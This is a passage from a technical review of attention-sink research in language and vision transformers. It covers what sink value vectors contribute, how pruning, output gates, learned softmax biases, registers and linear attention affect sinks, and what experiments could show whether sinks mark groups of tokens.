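The first token's value tends to point slightly away from other tokens' values, whereas a mere leftover that training had failed to remove should point in no particular direction. Mudarisov and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with other tokens' values was typically between −0.1 and −0.2 in all five models. Ordinary values were nearly perpendicular to one another in the Llama and Mistral models and had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 in the Gemma models. *Contribution Weights* reports similar figures for Llama-3.1-8B, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the first token's value and the others, and about 0.2 among the others.

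Both papers interpret this as active cancellation of the common push from ordinary values. How much this achieves depends on the lengths involved. Suppose that ordinary values have length 1, that the sink's value has length 0.2, and that the cosines are those measured in Llama-3.1-8B. An even average of many ordinary values then has length $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. If the sink gets 75 percent of the attention, the contributions are as follows:

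| | Along the common direction | At right angles to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 0.112 | 0 |
| Sink | −0.067 | 0.134 |
| **Head output** | **0.045** | **0.134** |

The sink cancels 60 percent of the common push, but it also adds a larger vector at right angles to that push. The output has a length of 0.141, compared with 0.112 if the sink's value were zero. A value with these proportions removes noise in one direction without making the head's total output smaller. Most of that output is a constant vector from the sink.

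*Contribution Weights* also shows that giving a sink more attention doesn't always shorten a head's output. In the head that it examines, the output is shortest when the sink gets well under 100 percent of the attention. The same happens in the example, where the output is shortest at 75 percent and lengthens to 0.2 when the sink gets all the attention.

*Contribution Weights* tests whether the model depends on this vector by gradually shrinking the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, leaving the rest of the token unchanged. On 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each, perplexity rose steadily as the value shrank. This is good evidence against a pure no-op, since removing a vector that does nothing should not affect perplexity, but it doesn't show what the vector is for. The model may need it to cancel noise, or later layers may have adapted to a constant that was present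 throughout training. The change also affects every head in 29 layers, so very small contributions from each could add up.

A sink can also be the largest contributor to a head's output even when its value is short. A sink with 80 percent of the attention and a value a tenth of the normal length contributes as much as an ordinary token with 8 percent of the attention, and more than any ordinary token with less. Mudarisov and colleagues measured each token's contribution as its attention weight times its value length, then classified heads by which token most often contributed the most. It was the first token in about 60 percent of the heads of LLaMA-3.2-1B and 51 percent of those of Gemma-7B. In the other three models, most heads had no single dominant source.

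Yoo and colleagues' shared-bias account of the video, audio and text model Qwen2.5-Omni fits these measurements. They also removed individual heads that attend heavily to sinks and found no consistent effect. Removing head 3 of layer 15, which gives sinks 76 percent of its attention, raised the overall score on their hallucination test by 1.36 percent, while removing head 10 of layer 24, which gives them 78 percent, lowered it by 3.91 percent.

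They take this as a sign that sink values do more than absorb attention. But a head that is inactive most of the time, like the apostrophe head, can still be essential when it becomes active, and removing the head removes that activity too. The result shows that attention to sinks poorly predicts which heads a model can do without, but it provides little evidence about the sink's value.

Another of their experiments bears on whether sinks can carry information about the text. Starting at the layer where sinks first appear, they let sink tokens attend to later tokens, which the causal mask normally prevents. The sinks' head outputs barely changed, and accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, which may be due to chance. Once a token has become a sink, it apparently takes in very little information, even when it can attend to the whole prompt.

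The value's length is an unreliable guide too. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin et al., 2026) studied a model that controls robots by generating 50 action tokens at a time. Earlier researchers had called the first and last action tokens sinks. Together, these two tokens received only 5.4 percent of the attention within the action sequence, compared with an even share of 4 percent, and their values had normal lengths. Setting those values to zero changed the robot's success rate by less than 4 percentage points.

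The same model's start token looked like a typical no-op sink, with a lot of attention and a small value vector. But setting that vector to zero raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 points in one run and 6.0 in another, so the vector had been harming the robot's performance. The same kind of change made Llama-3.1-8B worse.

None of this is evidence for marking yet. A start token has the same value in every prompt, but it could still mark tokens if they attend to it to different degrees. In the apostrophe head, for example, the start token's vector reaches every token except those that follow an apostrophe. One way to test this is to replace each token's own share of the vector with the average share:

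$$A_{is}v_s \;\rightarrow\; \bar A_s v_s$$

Every token then receives the same bias. The model should work about as well as before if a constant is enough, and worse if later layers use the differences between tokens. Shrinking the value for all tokens, as in the Llama experiment, can't separate these possibilities.

### Two kinds of sink in image models

Fesser and colleagues ran more complete tests on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Many of these models also have a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. The class token is the main sink in the early layers of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two widely used model families, but ordinary patches become the main sinks in deeper layers. Only some heads have sinks: in DINOv2-Large, some heads have one for nearly 80 percent of images, while neighbouring heads never do.

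They classified the sinks using two measurements they had developed on their synthetic tasks: the length of the sink's value vector relative to the other value vectors in the head, and the stable rank of the head's output.

In DINOv2-Giant, the sinks formed two clusters. Those in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, as no-op sinks should. Those in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and a stable rank near one, as in a broadcast. Both clusters also appeared in OpenAI's CLIP. A single trained model can therefore have sinks that serve both functions.

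They then changed the sinks' values, or removed the attention to them, and measured how much the patches' final-layer vectors changed.

| Change | Effect for no-op sinks | Effect for broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Sink's value set to zero | Small | Large |
| Replaced with the head's average sink value | Small | Much smaller than with an ordinary value |
| Replaced with a sink's value from another image | Small | Much smaller than with an ordinary value |
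| Replaced with an ordinary token's value | Larger | Large |
| Attention to the sink removed | Larger | Large |

The first column strongly supports the idea that sinks silence heads. These heads attend to the sink heavily enough to transmit a vector, as the result with the ordinary value shows, but the sink's own value has little effect. Removing attention to the sink does more damage than erasing its value, because softmax redistributes the removed attention to tokens with real content. Oskin found the same problem in Mistral-7B.

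The second column shows that other sinks do contribute. But swapping in another image's sink value changed much less, so a shared vector need not carry information about the input. For Zhang and colleagues' theory, this means that a long sink value in a language model would not by itself show that the value carries information such as whether a statement is true.

A constant vector could still mark a group of tokens, because group membership is encoded in which tokens attend to the sink. The image experiments hardly test this. In the image models they trained themselves, Fesser and colleagues count a token as a sink only if at least 90 percent of tokens give it at least half of their attention. If half the patches attended to one sink and half to another, neither would count. Their method therefore finds vectors that almost all tokens share, which could plausibly act as a bias but are unlikely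 to mark a group.

Sinks this dominant were also rare in those models. The standard version averaged 0.45 per image across 368 heads. Of these, 0.25 were no-op sinks, 0.09 were broadcast sinks, and the remaining 0.11 had values of intermediate length, so they didn't fit neatly into either category.

### Later sinks in language models

The language-model results above provide little evidence about the sinks that matter most for marking. Barbero and colleagues, Mudarisov and colleagues, *Contribution Weights* and Gu and colleagues all examined the first token. Oskin included later sinks but didn't separate them from the first one, and he moved attention instead of changing values. The image models have sinks at ordinary patches, but these models have no causal mask, so a sink's position in the sequence has a different significance.

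The limited evidence on the value vectors of later sinks is mixed. Guo and colleagues found no unusually short value vectors at later sinks in one test, but saw a full stop's value vector shrink during training in another. The two sinks in Phi-3 Medium had different value vectors, though it is unclear how different.

The most serious alternative to marking is that later sinks are copies of the first. The nearly parallel residual vectors of Wong and colleagues' secondary sinks suggest this. Extra copies could give heads somewhere to put their attention in the middle layers, where the first token's share dips. This explanation doesn't require a later component that reads marks. It fits Phi-3 Medium less well, unless the difference between the two values in that model is too small to matter.

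Swapping the values of later sinks, with the head's attention weights held fixed and on prompts whose answers depend on the grouping of tokens, would distinguish these possibilities. Take a text in which earlier tokens attend to the start token and later ones attend to a full stop. The accounts make different predictions for changes to the full stop's value:

| New value for the full stop | No-op | Same bias from every sink | Constant mark | Mark that carries information |
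|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No effect | Harm on most text | Harm when grouping matters | Harm |
| A similar full stop's value from another text | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Answer shifts towards the other text |
| The start token's value in the same head | No effect | No effect | The groups become harder to tell apart | The groups become harder to tell apart, and the information is lost |

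The test in the last row is crucial because giving both groups the start token's value removes only what distinguishes the two sinks. Setting the value to zero can't tell a bias from a mark, since we would expect some harm in either case. Swapping in a value from another text, as in the image experiments, can't tell a bias from a constant mark. If both groups get the start token's value and the model still answers questions about the grouping equally well, and later heads still attend within the same groups, then that head's sinks were not marking anything the model needed.

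Zhang and colleagues report no such swap in their February version. The swap would have to cover many heads, because several might write the same grouping into the residual stream.

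## What happens when sinks are damaged, removed or replaced

Researchers have also altered sinks by deleting weights after training or by building models that have less need for sinks. If sinks mark tokens, a model that loses its sinks should get worse at keeping the parts of a prompt separate, unless it can mark tokens another way. Pruned language models do get worse at this, but pruning does so much other damage that lost marks may not be the cause. Models with redesigned attention can have a much weaker first-token sink and still work at least as well as ordinary models.

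### How deleting weights can weaken a sink

Pruning compresses a model by setting many of its weights to zero. Wanda and SparseGPT are pruning methods that need no retraining. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then keeps the highest-scoring weights in each row. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights so that each layer's output on sample text stays close to the original.

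Zhang and Papyan (2024), in *OATS*, replace each weight matrix $W$ with the sum of a sparse matrix $S$, which consists mostly of zeros, and a low-rank matrix $L$. They first scale the columns by the size of their inputs $X$ on sample text:

$$WD \approx S + L, \qquad D = \sqrt{\text{diag}(X^\top X)}$$

OATS alternates between setting $L$ to the best approximation of $WD - S$ with a given rank and setting $S$ to the largest entries of $WD - L$. After 80 rounds it undoes the scaling. In the Phi-3 models, $L$ holds a quarter of the numbers that remain after compression. When OATS compresses a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix by half, $L$ has rank 320 and $S$ keeps 37.5 percent of the entries, whereas Wanda would keep 50 percent of the entries and have no $L$.

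A sink needs many queries to match one key, and a single direction in the weights can produce this match. That direction may be spread over millions of weights, each too small to look important. Suppose a matrix of this size contains random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, plus a rank-one pattern whose entries are all 0.05. The pattern has a singular value of 256, compared with about 143 for the strongest direction in the random part. OATS would therefore store the pattern in $L$, even though it can't be seen in any single weight.

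However, deleting the smallest half of the weights leaves about 93 percent of such a pattern, because the weights the pattern enlarges are more likely to survive. If the query and key matrices each lose 7 percent of such patterns, and the sink's lead over other tokens comes entirely from them, the lead shrinks by about 14 percent. In the earlier example with 1,000 tokens, this lowers the lead from 8.3 to 7.2 and the sink's share of attention from 80 to 56 percent.

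Wanda's scaling may also be too low for the weights that a sink depends on. A massive activation occurs at very few tokens, so averaging over a long text dilutes it. If a coordinate has the value 64 at one token and 1 at the other 2,047, its scaling factor is only 1.7 times that of a coordinate that is always 1, although the sink's key may depend on it almost entirely. OATS uses the same scaling, but $L$ can still preserve directions that Wanda would damage by removing individual weights.

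### Missing sinks in pruned versions of Phi-3 Medium

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues used OATS, Wanda and SparseGPT to compress Phi-3 Medium by 50 percent. Head 6 of layer 2 had clear sinks in both the original model and the OATS version. When the team set OATS's low-rank term $L$ to zero in that layer's query, key and value matrices, the sinks disappeared, along with the outlier feature in the head's output.

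They conclude that the low-rank terms are responsible for both. The sinks in the compressed model do depend on $L$, but OATS puts the strongest directions of each matrix into $L$ and leaves the rest to $S$, so removing $L$ could disrupt many attention patterns besides sinks. Deleting a similarly important part of $S$ would have been a useful control. Zhang and Papyan ran a compressed image model with each part alone and found that $S$ and $L$ attended to different regions of the picture, but they didn't use this test to study sinks.

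In head 16 of layer 36, the original model and the OATS version share a sink that is missing from the Wanda and SparseGPT versions. This comparison uses one prompt, a question about whether a statement follows from a short dialogue. By layer 36, the prompt has passed through dozens of other pruned layers. The sink may be missing because an earlier layer no longer prepares the token properly, rather than because this head's matrices lost their low-rank structure. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many sinks each method preserves across the model.

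### Why few-shot accuracy falls

Zhang and colleagues then tested the compressed models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with zero to five solved examples before each question. Without examples, the three versions scored about the same. Their scores diverged as the number of examples grew, and SparseGPT's version didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues argue that tags help a model tell the examples apart, so a model that has lost the tags can't use the examples well.

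Varying the number of examples is a sensible design because the test questions stay the same. But the paper never checks whether the tags are missing from the pruned models. It shows that some sinks disappear and accuracy falls, and infers that losing the sinks removes the tags, which lowers accuracy.

The OATS paper provides further results for the same model at the same compression:

| Version of Phi-3 Medium | MMLU with five examples | Eight tasks without examples | Perplexity |
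|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8% | 74.3% | 6.21 |
| OATS | 72.3% | 73.4% | 9.05 |
| Wanda | 69.8% | 71.0% | 10.12 |
| SparseGPT | 67.6% | 73.3% | 9.89 |

OATS beats Wanda by 2.5 points on five-shot MMLU and by 2.4 points on the tasks without examples, so its advantage over Wanda is not specific to few-shot prompts. SparseGPT fits the tagging argument better, since it nearly matches OATS on the tasks without examples but falls 4.7 points behind on MMLU. This comparison is rough because the two tests differ in content and difficulty. In the other three models that Zhang and Papyan tested, OATS led Wanda by more on five-shot MMLU than on the tasks without examples (by 6.6 versus 2.4 points in Llama-3 8B, for instance).

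Wanda is equivalent to OATS without the low-rank part $L$, so comparing the two shows how much $L$ helps. In Llama-3 8B, giving $L$ 10 percent of the remaining parameters raised the five-shot MMLU score from Wanda's 49.8 percent to 56.5 percent, and giving it 30 percent produced the same score.

But the low-rank part, $L$, is not enough to give OATS its advantage over Wanda. In Phi-3 Mini, Zhang and Papyan kept $L$ but replaced OATS's scaling with one based on the median size of each input, which ignores rare extreme values. The MMLU score fell from 60.0 to 55.5 percent, close to Wanda's 54.6. OATS's advantage therefore depends on its sensitivity to outliers, which would make sense if OATS works by preserving sinks. But the result fits equally well whether those sinks are no-ops or marks.

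Prompt length is another possible explanation, because each example adds tokens that draw attention away from the sink. In the calculation above, the weakened sink received 56 percent of the attention among 1,000 tokens. Among 5,000 tokens it would receive only 20 percent, while the undamaged sink would receive 44 percent. A head that uses the sink to keep its output small would then add more noise as the prompt grows, whether or not the sink marked anything. Adding irrelevant text of the same length instead of solved examples would help distinguish the two explanations.

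Zhang and Papyan (2025) make the same argument more broadly in *Low-Rank is Required for Pruning LLMs*. They attribute the decline in pruned models' performance to the loss of low-rank structure, which they consider crucial for maintaining sinks and hence for dividing a prompt into segments. The title's "required" is too strong for light pruning. In the OATS paper's results, Wanda at 30 percent compression lowered Llama-3 70B's MMLU score by only 0.5 points and did slightly better than OATS.

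A more direct test would be to insert the original model's sink contributions into the SparseGPT version and check whether examples help again. If they do, giving every group of tokens the same contribution would show whether the improvement depends on differences between the sinks.

### Halving the attention to a sink

In the informal post *Let That Sink In*, He and Liu (2025) halved the sink token's attention score in every layer, without deleting any weights, and the sink pattern disappeared. They conclude that the pattern forms only if tokens keep receiving updates along the sink's value vector. If they are right, this is a case of reading a mark, because the vector that a token receives from the sink in one layer helps its query match the sink's key in a later one.

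However, the intervention reduces the attention that He and Liu want to explain. They describe it both as halving the score and as halving the sink's update, which are different changes. Halving the score before softmax would itself destroy most sinks immediately. With 1,000 tokens, halving a score lead of 8.3 lowers the sink's share of attention from 80 to 6 percent. Shrinking only the sink's value and measuring attention in later layers would test their explanation without changing the attention directly.

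### Gates that let a head switch off

A head that can reduce its own output has less need for a no-op sink. An output gate does this by multiplying each coordinate of the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the receiving token:

$$\tilde o_i = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$$

The function $\sigma$ produces numbers between 0 and 1. If they are all close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes.

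Qiu and colleagues tested such gates in a model with 15 billion parameters. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to 94. When all heads shared one gate score, activations also fell, but the first token still received 30.1 percent of the attention. With context extended to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, while the ungated model scored 31.7. A strong first-token sink is therefore not necessary for working with long texts.

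These results fit the view that first-token sinks mainly keep head outputs small, but they provide little evidence about whether later sinks mark tokens. A gate depends only on the receiving token's vector, so in the separator task a first-layer gate would treat equal numbers on either side of the separator alike. The number after the separator would still need to get information from it. If later sinks exist to mark tokens, we would therefore expect them to survive gating better than first-token sinks, but we can't test this with the first-token figures.

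A gate can also change the mark. Suppose two tokens attend fully to a sink with the value (4, 4), but one has the gate (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). They receive (4, 0) and (0, 4), so a single sink gives them different marks. This works only if the tokens already differ in a way that affects their gates.

### A learned score with no value

OpenAI took another approach in its open-weight gpt-oss models. As OpenAI's *gpt oss* explains, every attention head has a learned bias in the denominator of softmax, which allows it to pay no attention to any token. If $S_{ij}$ is the usual score and $b$ is the learned number, the weights become

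$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^b + \sum_l e^{S_{il}}}$$

The attention weights now sum to less than one. The missing share acts like attention to an extra token whose value is always zero. MIT HAN Lab notes that the change adds one trainable number per head and that, in its model card, OpenAI credits the lab's work on attention sinks.

The learned score can replace a no-op sink, but it has no value vector, so it can't write a tag or supply the small constant vector that the first token passes on in models such as Llama-3.1-8B. A model that needs that constant vector would have to get it from a real token or from another part of the network.

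The learned score could still help a head use a real sink to mark tokens. Suppose that $b$ is 3, a separator has a score of 6, and ten ordinary tokens have scores of zero. A token that can attend to the separator puts 93 percent of its attention there. A token before the separator loses 67 percent of its attention to the learned score, so it receives a third of the average it would otherwise get from the ordinary tokens. The head therefore writes a strong mark on the later tokens and adds little to the earlier ones.

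### Registers and a separate global pathway

Registers are extra learned tokens that the model can use as working space. In image models, each register starts as the same vector for every image, and the model discards the registers before its final output. Fesser and colleagues found that four registers in DINOv2-Giant absorbed nearly all the attention that had gone to sinks at patches and the class token. Both functions of the sinks moved to the registers, where most sinks had short value vectors, as no-ops do, and a smaller group had value vectors of normal length and appeared to broadcast.

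A register at the start of a causal language model's input can't attend to later tokens, so it can't collect information from them and send it back, as an image register can with patches. Several such registers could provide several constant vectors, but every later token could attend to all of them, so they wouldn't indicate which tokens come after a particular full stop.

Fesser and colleagues also built a pathway for shared information that doesn't use a token at all. In each layer, the model computes a weighted average $g$ of all tokens and adds it back to each of them:

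$$g = \sum_j \pi_j W_1x_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + o_i + \gamma_i W_2g$$

The weights $\pi_j$ sum to one, and $\gamma_i$ is a gate between 0 and 1 for each receiving token. Because $g$ has no position in the sequence, it can't become an attention sink. The weights $\pi_j$ can still concentrate on one token, so the pathway resembles an attention head in which all tokens share one query.

They tested it on the global broadcast task, in which every token must receive a copy of one source token. With the pathway alone, the second attention layer continued to use a sink, which received 91 percent of the attention, as in the model without a pathway. They then added a penalty on the share of the attention output that is common to all tokens:

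$$P = \frac{\|\bar o\|^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|o_i\|^2}$$

With the penalty, the largest average share of attention on any token fell to 6 percent in both layers, while the error barely changed, from 0.140 to 0.144. Replacing $g$ with its value from another input changed the output in nearly the right direction (cosine similarity 0.89).

In a separate version, every token received $g$ with equal weight. After training with the penalty, removing the second layer's attention output from this version left the error at 0.365, while removing $g$ raised it to 1.654. Broadcasting therefore does not require a sink, but the model kept using one until training penalized it.

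The penalty targets broadcasts to every token and has less effect on marks that only some tokens receive. If a head adds the same vector to a share $p$ of the tokens and nothing to the rest, then $P = p$. The penalty is therefore 1 for a broadcast to all tokens and 0.1 for a mark on a tenth of them. If half of the tokens receive $u$ and the other half receive $-u$, the mean is zero and so is the penalty, even though the head has separated the two groups perfectly. A model trained with this penalty could lose its broadcast sinks and still mark tokens through attention.

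### What replaced the sinks in image models

Fesser and colleagues trained four versions of a large image model for 50 epochs. They used the relative length of the sinks' value vectors to count no-op and broadcast sinks, then tested the models' vectors with linear probes. The ImageNet score is classification accuracy, and the ADE20K and VOC 2012 scores measure how well the predicted regions of an image overlap with the true ones.

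| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet | ADE20K | VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.602 | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 0.610 | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.549 | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gate, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.606 | 0.217 | 0.610 |

They interpret the rise to 3.80 as shared computation shifting into broadcast sinks once the gate had taken over silencing heads. More than half of all sinks in the gated model were at the class token, which represents the whole image, so some broadcasting would be unsurprising. Adding the penalized pathway then reduced the number of broadcast sinks by 86 percent.

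However, the count uses the length of the sink's value vector before the gate acts. In an ordinary model, a strong sink with a long value vector must contribute something to the head's output. In a gated model, such a sink contributes almost nothing if the head's gate is closed. Some of the 3.80 sinks may therefore be in heads that output almost nothing and no longer need a short value vector to do so. The fall to 0.53 is also hard to interpret because the penalty acts on the attention output before the gate. Measuring each sink's contribution after the gate would show how much these sinks broadcast.

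The drop in no-op sinks depends on the counting rule too. The counts in the table allow up to 10 percent of tokens to attend elsewhere. When Fesser and colleagues allowed no exceptions, even the standard model had at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image. The rise in broadcast sinks, by contrast, appeared at every threshold they tried.

Models with fewer broadcast sinks did not consistently get better probe scores. The version with the fewest had the worst scores, while the version with all three changes had the best scores on ADE20K and VOC 2012 despite having more broadcast sinks than the standard model. The improvements are small, and Fesser and colleagues trained each version only once. The two versions with the pathway also started with a much larger scale factor on the outputs of their attention and feed-forward layers, so the pathway and penalty may not explain all of the differences.

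Their separate experiments with registers used three training runs per version. Registers hardly changed ImageNet accuracy, which was about 69.3 percent with them and 69.4 percent without, but they raised the ADE20K score from 0.166 to 0.187 and the VOC 2012 score from 0.438 to 0.499. Adding gates as well raised these two scores further, to about 0.20 and 0.52. Giving sinks a dedicated place can evidently help an image model even if the sinks remain.

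### Long-context models without strong sinks

Some recent language models, such as Kimi K3, replace most of their softmax attention. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens, and it uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and gated attention in the other 24. Rizwan and colleagues point out that its developers report benchmark scores at one million tokens but no sink measurements, while the study of gated attention measured sinks only in texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

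They therefore trained four models with about one million parameters each: one with softmax attention, one with gated softmax attention, and two with mixtures of linear and gated attention. Changing the training objective removed almost all of the sink from an otherwise unchanged model. Gating didn't reproduce its published effect at this small scale, so these results may not apply to Kimi K3. Attention to the first token, massive activations and the models' preference for certain positions changed independently of one another.

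None of these measurements shows whether tokens still form groups. A model could give the first token little attention and still mark tokens through a sink at a later full stop. It could also mark them without any sink. The linear layers that Rizwan and colleagues use keep a running memory $H_t$, which each token updates and then reads:

$$H_t = \text{Diag}(a_t)\,H_{t-1} + k_tv_t^\top, \qquad o_t = (H_t^\top q_t)\odot g_t$$

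Here $a_t$ controls how quickly the memory fades and $g_t$ is an output gate. If a separator writes a distinctive vector into this memory, every later token with a matching query can read it, but earlier tokens can't. The weights don't have to sum to one, so the layer doesn't need a place for spare attention. The main limitation is that the vector fades. If $a_t$ is 0.999 at every step, 37 percent of the vector remains after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 percent after 10,000. The model can avoid this by keeping $a_t$ closer to one for the part of the memory that stores the vector.

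We can't tell whether trained models use such a substitute from Qiu and colleagues' gating results, as Rizwan and colleagues describe them, or from the small long-context models. Few-shot prompts could help test this. If language models need sinks to tell examples apart, a gated model with weak sinks at every position should gain less from additional examples than an ungated model trained on the same data. If it gains just as much, researchers could look for the same groups in its residual stream and test whether its answers depend on them. This would show whether the model marks tokens in another way or never needed the marks.
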